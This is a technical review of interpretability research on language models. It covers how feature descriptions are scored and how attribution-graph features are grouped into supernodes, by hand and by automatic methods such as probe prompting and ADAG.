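While developing ADAG, which also groups neurons automatically, Arora and colleagues compared human and machine descriptions of eight groups of neurons that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An expert and an explainer model received the same examples and wrote two descriptions of each group, one of the prompt tokens that activated it and one of its effects on possible next tokens. A simulator model then used each description to predict the measured values, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and measured values. For the explainer model, the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts.

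| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

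On inputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 and the model's averaged 0.774. Each scored higher on four groups, and the expert's four included all three say-X groups. On outputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.648 and the model's averaged 0.812. The model's scored higher on seven groups and tied on "say Austin". Arora and colleagues conclude that the model was about as good as the expert at describing inputs and much better at describing outputs.

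Selecting the best of 20 attempts makes the model look better than a typical attempt would. If scores for the same group follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation of just 0.09 would put the best attempt about 0.17 above a typical one, which is as large as the gap on outputs. The 0.09 is only an illustration, but Arora and colleagues did find that going from 5 attempts to 20 raised input scores substantially. The expert had no such selection, so a single attempt by the model would probably have lost to the expert on inputs. The selection is reasonable for a practical pipeline, since extra attempts take little compute. But the same score was used to select the winner and to measure its quality, so scoring the winner on new examples would have given a fairer estimate.

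The scoring may also have favored the model because, for outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and acted as the simulator, and it may predict better from its own phrasing than from a person's. The format probably matters too. Elsewhere in the study, Haiku's output descriptions include long lists of the tokens that a group promotes, which help a simulator make predictions but don't fit in a box on a diagram. Another model shortened the descriptions to a few words for the finished graphs, so the scores don't apply to the labels that readers see.

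The comparison used only one expert, so it also can't show how much experts differ from each other. Its eight groups all come from one circuit, and groups such as "Dallas" and "Texas" are among the easiest to recognize, so it can't show how a model would do on less familiar material.

These results don't contradict the preference of Ameisen and colleagues for human labels, which they state in a note, without measurements, and for a different task. Their analysts labeled individual transcoder features and could consult neighboring features, which Arora and colleagues gave to neither the expert nor the model. The explainer models also differed, and models had improved in the year between the two papers. The newer result suggests that a model can match an expert when both see the same evidence and a simulator scores the labels. It doesn't show whether the model's labels would lead an analyst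 to the right circuit.

### What a high score means

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether high scores show that a model has learned something. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. The random versions have learned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

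In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones. In a control condition that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector at the model's input, scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests an explanation. In an ordinary random model, a word such as "story" enters as the same vector every time, and later layers scramble it in a consistent way, so an SAE can find a feature for "story" and the label "story" is correct. The features Heap and colleagues found in random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which fits the idea that they become more abstract. The scores did not reflect this difference between random and trained models.

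The result shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, because a feature that only detects a word can score just as well. In an attribution graph, a high average could come mostly from the input features, which are the easiest to label, and hide poor labels in the middle layers. The result does not show that labels for trained models are wrong, or that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the second interpretation.

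Scores for individual features have a further problem, because they can change when nothing about the feature has. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each experiment while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

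Variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes between conditions. An ICC near 1 means features keep their relative scores, and van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor. The table lists their values for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of activating passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
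| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely depended on how a description was worded. But the ranking of features changed almost completely when they were scored on a new random sample of passages from the same collection. With either score, the ten best features in one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Some of the change between text collections may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia, but that can't explain changes between samples from the same collection. Average scores were much steadier, so they can still be useful for comparing methods. An analyst has little reason to rely on a single score when deciding whether to trust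 the label on a particular node.

A feature can be described without using passages, so that the description doesn't depend on which passages were sampled. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's output vector directly into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can also describe features that were not in its training data. Any score that relies on passages would still depend on the sample.

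A scorer can sometimes get the right answer without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing data that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the activating passages were 17 tokens long and had their strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had done the scoring. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.

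The language models probably weren't using this shortcut, because they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a high score on such data can't prove that the description helped. Chen recommends also reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and the score the same model gets when the descriptions are shuffled among features. On passages cut at random points, one simulator scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which shows that descriptions can carry real information.

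A low score is ambiguous too, because either the description or the feature may be at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps people tell these cases apart. It shows descriptions from three explainers, their scores on three measures, and the passages that activate the feature. Reviewers first check whether two similar features split one concept arbitrarily, then whether the descriptions match the passages. If they don't match, the explainer may have missed a word form or topic that the passages share, and a better prompt could fix the label. If the passages have nothing in common, the feature itself is noisy and rewriting the label won't help. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the explainers as a sign of reliability, but caution that models can agree because they share biases, so a person still reads the passages.

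## Grouping features into supernodes by hand

Even with good labels, a pruned graph is hard to read because several nodes often have nearly the same label and seem to have nearly the same function. Merging these nodes into a supernode replaces them with one box, such as "Texas" in the Dallas diagrams.

Patel and colleagues counted the groups in 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs that people had annotated by hand for the circuit-tracer library. On average, each graph had 33.7 features in 6.6 groups, or about five features per group. The groups cover only about 6% of the roughly 585 features in a pruned graph.

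### The acronym example

Grouping is easiest to justify for the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The three "Digital" features differ only in ways that don't matter for the acronym, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as a unit. Three separate boxes would triple the number of arrows and suggest that the differences matter.

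The rest of their diagram has similar groups. The "Digital" group leads to "say D_", where the underscore stands for any letter, and the "Analytics" group leads to "say _A". Features for "Group" promote G as the last letter. These paths all lead to features for "say DAG". Another group responds to being inside an acronym, and one more responds to the N that has already appeared. The word "National" has very little influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

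Grouping reduces the number of boxes in the diagram without removing any nodes. Stricter pruning also makes the diagram smaller, but it removes part of the explanation. On a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", lowering the pruning threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 cut the graph from 55 nodes to 27 and its completeness score from 0.70 to 0.58.

### Why features resemble each other

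Feature splitting is one reason an attribution graph can show a single concept as several features. When researchers train a transcoder with more features, several narrower features often replace a broad one from the smaller version. For example, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose might split into one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis. The graph will show these narrower features even if the model itself uses a single broad concept.

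Features split more as a CLT gets larger. Ameisen and colleagues compared five CLTs, with between 300,000 and 30 million features, on twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". One feature in the smallest CLT was active on six of the prompts, while almost half of the "during" features in the largest were active on only one prompt. A smaller CLT would therefore need less grouping, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

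A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *do sparse autoencoders find true features* points out that splitting could in principle continue until the features no longer reflected any structure in the data, but still considers too much splitting better than too little. Researchers can find a circuit even if some of its features are split, whereas too little splitting leaves polysemantic features. On this view, near-duplicates are acceptable, and the analyst brings them back together by grouping them.

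Another cause is amplification, where a model strengthens the same signal in layer after layer. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially across layers. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so a signal that stays the same size becomes harder to detect. Suppose a Texas signal has size 3 when the whole stream has size 10. If the stream grows to 40, the signal must grow to 12 to keep the same share. Heimersheim and Turner observed this growth in three families of models and suggested that it makes room for new information by making old information relatively smaller. The model must then keep amplifying any old information that later layers use.

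Per-layer transcoders show each round of amplification as a separate feature, as in the chain of Copenhagen features that the CLT collapsed, so graphs made with them should need more grouping.

The Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues published for Gemma-2-2B may contain an example of amplification. Its Texas group has six nodes, all at the token "Dallas", in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. Amplification would produce this pattern, but six narrower Texas features that happened to sit in different layers would look much the same.

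Some features are similar only on the prompt being studied. The three "Digital" features may represent distinctions that the model uses on other prompts, for instance when it has to match the capitalization of a word. A graph can also contain near-duplicate nodes because a feature active at two tokens appears as two nodes.

What the analyst loses by grouping features depends on why the features are similar. If one concept has split into several features, grouping them restores it and loses little. If the features are steps by which the model amplifies a signal, grouping them hides those steps. If they share only one relevant property, the group may make no sense on another prompt. The analyst can rarely tell from the graph which case applies.

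### Deciding what belongs together

Ameisen and colleagues choose how to group features based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features with similar embedding effects (which input tokens directly activate them) or logit effects, and sometimes features with similar edges. They also tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce the full range of groupings they needed.

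Two general preferences guide the grouping. The members of a group should promote each other, though this can apply only to members in different layers, because features in the same layer have no edges between them. Their effects on later nodes should also have the same sign. This would keep a feature that makes "Austin" less likely out of a "say Austin" group, even if its top activations look just like those of the other members.

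Different criteria can lead to different groups, as two features from the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=" show.

| | "_6 + _9" feature | "Sum ends in 5" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active on | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | Any sum ending in 5 |
| Directly promotes | Numbers ending in 5 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| Receives input from | Features for the last digits | Lookup table features such as "_6 + _9" |

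Grouping by logit effects would merge these two features, while grouping by context or incoming edges would keep them apart. The merged diagram would show the digit features leading directly to a general "ends in 5" box, a step that no single feature can perform because of the parallelogram constraint. It would therefore leave out the lookup table, which is the most interesting part of the computation.

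The two general preferences would not prevent this mistake. The "_6 + _9" feature promotes the "sum ends in 5" feature, and both push the output toward 95. The same is true of successive steps in almost any circuit. Dallas features promote Texas features, and both favor "Austin", but merging them would remove the step that the diagram is supposed to show. An analyst can use the preferences to rule out some bad groups, but has to decide what the steps are in order to distinguish two versions of one step from two successive steps.

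The right level of detail also depends on the prompt, as Patel and colleagues note in their instructions to a language model for grouping features. Their example is the Dallas prompt, where features for the surrounding Southern states might form one group while Texas stays separate. If the prompt asked which region Dallas is in, grouping Texas with its neighbors would probably make more sense.

Another decision is whether to group nodes at different tokens. Hanna and colleagues handled this differently in two graphs. In the Dallas graph, feature 15589 in layer 20 is active on both "Dallas" and the final "is". They put the "Dallas" node in the Texas group and left the "is" node out. In their graph for "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", the Spanish version of the basketball prompt, feature 4818 in layer 21 is active on both "Jordan" and the final "al". They put both nodes in the "basketball"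 group.

Keeping the nodes apart shows that information about Texas is present both at the city's name and where the model makes its prediction, while putting them together gives a simpler picture of where "basketball" comes from. But a reader who compared the two diagrams without checking which features each group contains could easily mistake the difference in grouping for a difference in the models' computations.

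### Edges between supernodes

Once the groups are in place, the diagram needs arrows between them. Adding up all the edges from one group to another would make large groups look important just because they have many members. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate a weighted average of the members' inputs. In slightly simplified notation, the edge from a source group *s* to a target group *t* is

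*W(s → t)* = Σᵢ *fᵢ* (Σⱼ *A′ᵢⱼ*) / Σᵢ *fᵢ*

The symbols are best understood as follows, by analogy with the input shares in the influence calculation:

- *i* stands for each node in the target group, and *j* for each node in the source group.
- *A′ᵢⱼ* is the share of node *i*'s input that comes from node *j*.
- Σⱼ *A′ᵢⱼ* is therefore the share of node *i*'s input that comes from the source group as a whole.
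- *fᵢ*, which Ameisen and colleagues call "frac_external", is the share of node *i*'s input that comes from outside its own group.

Suppose the target group has two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 0.4 from the source group. The second gets half its input from the first member and half from outside, including 0.2 from the source group.

| Target node | External fraction *f* | Input from source group | Product |
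|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.5 | | 0.50 |

The edge is 0.50 / 1.5, or about 0.33. This is higher than the ordinary average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.30, because the formula weights the first node more heavily.

The weighting matters more when a group contains a chain of amplification. For example, a group might have three Texas features, of which only the first receives input directly from the Dallas group. Dallas supplies 0.8 of that feature's input, and the rest also comes from outside the Texas group, so its external fraction is 1. The other two get most of their input from within the group, and their external fractions are 0.2 and 0.1. An ordinary average would give an edge from Dallas to Texas of 0.8 / 3, or 0.27, while the formula gives 0.8 / 1.3, or 0.62. The higher figure better reflects how heavily the group depends on Dallas, even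 though two of its members receive nothing from Dallas directly.

The members of a source group should also affect later nodes in the same direction, because otherwise the formula produces an arrow that misrepresents them. Suppose one member supplies +0.3 of a target's input and another supplies −0.3. If the calculation keeps the signs, the two cancel and the arrow disappears. If it uses absolute values, as the influence calculation does, they add up to a strong arrow of 0.6.

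An edge between two features is fixed once the software has computed the graph, but an edge between two supernodes also depends on how the analyst groups the features. If the analyst separated the two target nodes in the table, the underlying graph would stay the same, but the arrow of 0.33 would become two arrows, of 0.4 and 0.2. A new arrow of 0.5 would also appear from the first target node to the second.

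### The "Michael Jordan" group

A harder case is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The diagram by Ameisen and colleagues has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. The other starts from a group of features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads to basketball features, which make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely.

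The celebrity group is very mixed. It includes features that respond to the name "Michael", a feature that already responds to the full name in layer 1, and features for other celebrities. It also includes polysemantic features, such as one that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to the name. Ameisen and colleagues include polysemantic features if they share a property relevant to the prompt.

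There is a good argument for including the "synergy" feature. The word "synergy" isn't in the prompt, so something else must activate the feature, and Michael Jordan's name is the obvious candidate. An attribution graph describes one prompt, so the feature's behavior on other prompts may not matter. Leaving it out would also remove some of the information about Jordan that reaches the later features.

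But the test is easy to pass. Any feature active on "Jordan" in this prompt responds in some way to the text up to that point, so an analyst could say that it also responds to Michael Jordan. The outgoing edges provide a stricter test. If the "synergy" feature promotes the same basketball features as the other members, the analyst has a reason to group it with them besides the token they share.

The feature's other meaning can also affect an experiment. A feature has the same output vector whether "synergy" or "Michael Jordan" activates it. If a researcher turns up the whole group, any effects this vector has on business vocabulary will grow along with its effects on basketball, and someone relying on the label "Michael Jordan" would not expect that.

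The group also hides much of how the model recognizes the name. Ameisen and colleagues think a complex set of mechanisms brings together information about Michael Jordan at the token "Jordan", and their diagram places features from different stages of this process in one box. That is reasonable for studying how the model gets from the athlete to the sport, but it would be a poor choice for studying how the model identifies the athlete.

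### What a group hides

Grouping features into a supernode hides the edges between them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, followed by a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If an analyst put all the Copenhagen features in one box and all the Denmark features in another, arrows would run both ways between the boxes, forming a loop. The original graph has no loops because every edge between features leads to a later layer. A reader of the grouped diagram could no longer tell which city or country features came first.

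Groups that span several tokens hide the movement of information between them. The "basketball" group in the Spanish graph contains four nodes at "Jordan" and two at "al". Information about basketball presumably has to move from the athlete's name to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The diagram omits this step because it shows the group as a single box.

The boxes also don't show how many features they contain. In the acronym diagram, "say D_" has six features and "say _A" has only one, which is partly why the two groups need different steering strengths to show an effect.

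A group's label can also cover several roles. In the Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues grouped four features from layers 7, 16, 17 and 21 under the label "capital cities / say a capital city". These are two different roles, since a feature that responds to text about capitals doesn't necessarily promote the name of one. To find where the model goes from representing capitals to naming one, a reader has to open the individual features.

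### Using groups on other prompts

A supernode consists of features at particular token positions, so an analyst can't simply copy it to a new prompt. The analyst can update the positions fairly easily when the wording changes, but different features may be active, which is a more serious problem.

Suppose an analyst groups four "say during" features in the graph for one of the "during" prompts. On the next prompt, one of the four might be active along with three new ones, so the original list would miss most of the new group. In the largest CLT, the two lists might not overlap at all. Both graphs would still have a box labeled "say during", and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model used the same mechanism twice.

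Grouping features by the word they promote is sensible if the analyst only wants to show that the model is about to output "during". It is less useful for explaining *why* the model outputs that word, because the features may respond to different contexts, such as a historical period in one prompt and a medical procedure in another. The shared label leaves out these differences, which would be part of the explanation.

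A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature can be inactive on cases that more specific features cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. A "U.S. city" group might contain this feature on a prompt about Chicago but would need a different one on a prompt about New York. An analyst who reused the Chicago list would find the general feature inactive and might conclude that the model had not represented New York as a city.

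Sometimes two groups of features play the same role without sharing any concept, like the Texas features for Dallas and the California features for Oakland. An analyst comparing the two circuits could match the groups because both represent the state that contains the city. This description fits every prompt of this type, but it identifies a role in the circuit rather than a set of features, so the analyst still has to find the features that fill the role for each prompt.

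Ameisen and colleagues describe grouping by hand as a workaround for features at the wrong level of detail. They say it takes a lot of work, probably loses information, and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalizes. They think a better solution would be a transcoder with features at several levels of detail, so that a broad "say during" feature could exist alongside narrower ones. Other researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" versions of sparse autoencoders with this aim, as well as "meta-SAEs" that combine related features after training. An analyst could then choose a level of detail without grouping individual features by hand.

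Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine circuits for individual prompts into one account of how a model performs a task. They think this may require ways to label and group features on a larger scale, since both steps are still highly manual.

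## Grouping features automatically

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms and found them insufficient. The algorithms used the features' fixed output vectors, also called decoder vectors, and the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of edge weights between nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues don't describe the failures, but their diagrams suggest some reasons for them. A feature's decoder vector is the same on every prompt, but the right group for the feature depends on the prompt. The three "Digital" features belong together when the model is building an acronym, but they might not belong together on a prompt about digital cameras. Edges change with the prompt, but they represent only direct effects, so features in the same group can have quite different edges. In a chain of Texas features, for example, the first may get its input from "Dallas" and the others mostly from earlier Texas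 features.

Three later pipelines use other evidence to group features. Probe prompting compares how features behave on a set of related prompts. ADAG compares features by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect. Patel and colleagues have a language model sort written descriptions of the features.

### Probe prompting

An analyst who suspects that a feature stands for Texas can test this on new prompts. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) automated this check and used the results to group features. Birardi and Paulo revised the method in June 2026 and ran it on many more prompts.

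The method starts from the attribution graph for one prompt, the seed prompt. In the revised version, the software keeps the most influential features that together account for 95% of the influence, usually 200 to 700 features. A language model predicts which concepts the graph contains and writes four or five short prompts about them, called probes. For a seed prompt about Wilmington, the probes include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The probes keep much of the seed prompt's wording but change its content. A feature that detects the word "is" should be active at "is" in both probes, while a feature for Delaware should be active wherever the name appears.

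The software then records each feature's activation on every token of every probe. It notes where the activation peaks, and whether that token is a content word such as "Delaware" or one of 87 function words such as "is" and "the". It also measures how concentrated the activation is:

concentration = (peak − mean) / peak

Activations of 12, 0, 0 and 0 on four tokens have a mean of 3, which gives (12 − 3) / 12, or 0.75. Activations of 12, 10, 8 and 10 have a mean of 10, which gives 0.17. These measurements make up the feature's activation signature. The software checks the signature against fixed rules in order and assigns the feature one of four roles based on the first match.

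| Order | Role | Rule, slightly simplified | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word detector | Peaks on one particular token in at least 80% of probes | "iPhone", layer 0 |
| 2 | Say-X | Much more active on function words than on content words, and in layer 7 or later | "Say (founder)", layer 11 |
| 3 | Relationship | Median concentration below 0.45 | "(Capital) related", layer 7 |
| 4 | Concept | In layer 3 or earlier, or peaks mostly on content words | "Hopper", layer 4 |

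The software names word detectors and concept features after the content word where they are most active. It names a say-X feature after the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forward from "is" or "the" and backward from "of". It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode. It leaves out features that match no rule and those whose role or name holds on fewer than 60% of the probes.

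These rules label feature 74108 "Say (capital)", though it looks like an "is" detector on the Dallas prompt. It fits the say-X rule because it is active on several different function words in the probes and is in layer 20, above the minimum of 7. Its strongest activation is on the "the" before "capital city", and searching forward from there leads to "capital".

The result depends on the probes. If the feature had peaked on "is" in every probe, the first rule as published would have classified it as an "is" detector. The name also depends on the probes, since a forward search from "is" leads to "Austin" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the feature is also quite active.

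Names can also be too narrow. Birardi and Paulo present the "Hopper" feature as representing the artist Edward Hopper. It peaks on that name but is also active on "paintings" and "painter" in a probe that doesn't mention Hopper. No other artist appears in the probes, so they can't show whether the feature would respond as strongly to Monet. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near-miss probes, which differ from the seed prompt in one concept that the model might confuse. These would address the problem directly.

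The same weakness appears when one feature is in two graphs. Fifteen features belong to "Say (Austin)" in the graph for Dallas and to "Say (Sacramento)" in the graph for Oakland. Birardi and Paulo count these changes as appropriate, since each name fits its prompt. But a feature has the same output vector in both graphs, so most of these features probably promote something more general, such as the names of capitals. Across pairs of prompts about US states, 77% of shared features kept their group, 16% moved to a group that fit the new prompt, and 7% moved to an unrelated one. For prompts about books, 40% moved to an unrelated group, though Birardi and Paulo suspect that their software matched literary names badly.

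It is unclear whether the method forms better groups than ordinary clustering. The first version compared it with clustering by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the probe-prompting groups, 43% of activation peaks fell on the group's most common peak token, compared with 18% in the cosine clusters. Activation patterns within a group were also much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.76 against 0.13. But because probe prompting uses peak tokens to form its groups, they were bound to do well on a test of shared peak tokens. The revised version has no such comparison, because the field has no standard clustering method to use as a baseline.

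On the Dallas prompt, the revised method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, or about 57 per group, compared with four or five per group in the human-annotated circuit. Across 82 graphs, the automatic circuits had an average completeness score of 0.89 and an average replacement score of 0.69, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human circuit. These scores depend on which features the method keeps, not on how it groups them, so shuffling the features among the supernodes would not change the scores. Few readers would check 57 features to see whether they belong together.

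Moving each of the main hand-set thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features, although the paper still lists this sensitivity as unmeasured in its limitations. The choice of four roles is more arbitrary. When Birardi and Paulo applied clustering methods that don't fix the number of groups in advance, the methods favored between 8 and 13 groups.

All the prompts in the revised study are in English and ask for a fact in two steps, such as the author of the book that features a given character. On the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), the English version of the method formed no coherent groups. The method worked only after Birardi added French function words. A graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU. Birardi and Paulo tested the groups causally by swapping one entity for another in the original model.

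### ADAG

Probe prompting names a feature based on where it is active, without measuring its effect on the output, so a feature that is active just before "Austin" but makes "Austin" less likely would get the name "Say (Austin)". ADAG avoids this mistake by measuring a feature's effects as well as its causes. Arora and colleagues applied it to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the procedure would work for transcoder features too.

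For each neuron on each prompt, ADAG calculates an attribution profile with two parts. The input attribution is how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation *m*. Arora and colleagues also used this measure to study locality bias. The output contribution is how much the neuron adds to the score *yⱼ* of each candidate next token *j*.

output contribution to candidate *j* = *m* × ∂*yⱼ*/∂*m*

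Both parts of the profile include effects that pass through other neurons along the way.

ADAG then compares neurons in pairs. *A* is the cosine similarity of their input attributions, and *C* is the cosine similarity of their output contributions. After replacing negative values with zero, it combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2*AC* / (*A* + *C*)

The harmonic mean is zero if either value is zero, so two neurons count as similar only if they respond to similar parts of the prompt and push the output in a similar direction.

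| | P | Q | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution from "state" and "Dallas" | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Output contribution to "Austin" and "Texas" | 4, 3 | 0, 5 | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |

Their similarity is 2 × 0.96 × 0.60 / 1.56, or 0.74. If Q lowered the score of "Texas" by 5 instead of raising it, *C* would be −0.60, ADAG would replace it with zero, and the similarity would drop to zero. An ordinary average of 0.96 and −0.60 would be 0.18, which would still count in favor of grouping two neurons with opposing effects.

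ADAG averages each pair's similarity over all the prompts where both neurons appear in the circuit. Pairs that never appear together get zero. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network with stronger links between more similar neurons and looks for a way to divide the network without cutting many strong links. If *S* is the table of similarities and *D* is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to all the neurons, the calculation starts from

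*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *S* *D*^(−1/2)

where *I* is the identity matrix. To form *k* groups, the software finds the eigenvectors of *L* with the *k* smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these *k* numbers serve as its coordinates. Neurons with strong links to each other get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups. A person still has to choose *k*. Arora and colleagues used 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals.

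They compared this procedure with several alternatives on the same questions. Each row below is for 64 groups.

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| ADAG with an ordinary mean | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| ADAG without scaling by *D* | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means on the raw profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the raw profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

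Variation in group size is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a high value means a few groups are much larger than the rest. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Opposed pairs are pairs of neurons in the same group whose output contributions all have opposite signs.

ADAG clearly beats the simpler methods, but most of the gain comes from the scaling by *D*, and the harmonic mean adds much less. A silhouette score of 0.19 is also low in absolute terms. Many neurons must be nearly as close to another group as to their own, so a different choice of *k* could easily move them to another group. These measures, like those for probe prompting, also give higher scores for properties that the researchers built into the method.

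Ablation is a more independent check. Arora and colleagues set all the neurons in one group to zero and recorded how the model then answered "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

| Group set to zero | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" 93.4%, "Oklahoma" 3.2% |
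| "capital city initiation" | "Austin" 87.9%, "Texas" 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" 98.4%, "Texas" 1.2% |

These results fit the labels, which language models wrote. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the model's prediction of which state's capital to name is much less certain. "Oklahoma" is presumably the start of "Oklahoma City". Without the group for starting a capital's name, the model names the state instead. Setting any one of the other 21 groups in the results table to zero has little effect, with "Austin" staying between 94% and 97%. Several of these groups have labels about other states, such as "Hawaii Hilo".

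One limitation is that the "Dallas Texas" group combines the city and the state, which human analysts treat as separate steps. The ablation shows that the model relies on this group to choose Austin, but not that it infers Texas from Dallas first. ADAG's formulas make such mergers likely. A Texas neuron gets much of its activation from the word "Dallas", through the Dallas neurons, so its input attribution resembles theirs. Both kinds of neuron also end up promoting "Austin". An attribution profile covers the whole path from input to output, so it contains little information about which neuron comes first.

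Results on other prompts were less clear. On one whose answer is Atlanta, setting the "Georgia Savannah" group to zero cut the probability of "Atlanta" to 5.5%, while "Georgia" was at 75.8%. Ablating several other groups left "Georgia" at about 63%, which is probably close to its normal value. Removing a group for Georgia seems to have made the word "Georgia" more likely, which one would not expect from the label. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a group called "Sacramento S-capitals" cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues describe that group as covering capitals broadly, so its label was much too narrow.

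ADAG also sorted the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses for 10,000 two-digit sums into 256 groups. In the circuit for 18 + 24, one group is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. These groups resemble the shortcuts that earlier researchers found in the model. But zeroing or doubling any single group did not change the model's top answer from 42. Several paths may contribute to the same answer, so even a well-chosen group could have little effect on its own. Arora and colleagues also found groups that influenced how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

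### Having a language model sort the features

Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest method that would still give useful groups. Their pipeline runs on Gemma-2-2B graphs with per-layer transcoders, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, does all the labeling and grouping. It first describes each feature from five passages and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

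1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and assigns those features to them.
2. It goes through the remaining features 50 at a time and adds them to existing groups or leaves them ungrouped. It can create a new group, but the instructions say this should be rare.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant.

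In every phase, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens. The instructions require it to separate features for a concept from features that promote or suppress the corresponding word. They also specify what counts as relevant and other things an analyst would normally decide. The pipeline does not use a feature's layer, position or edges.

It costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features, and about 60 cents for one with 585.

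Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. It found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. On two others, the graph contained suitable features that the pipeline failed to group, and on the last, the graph contained no suitable features. Suppressing or amplifying the groups it found moved the probability of the correct answer in the expected direction.

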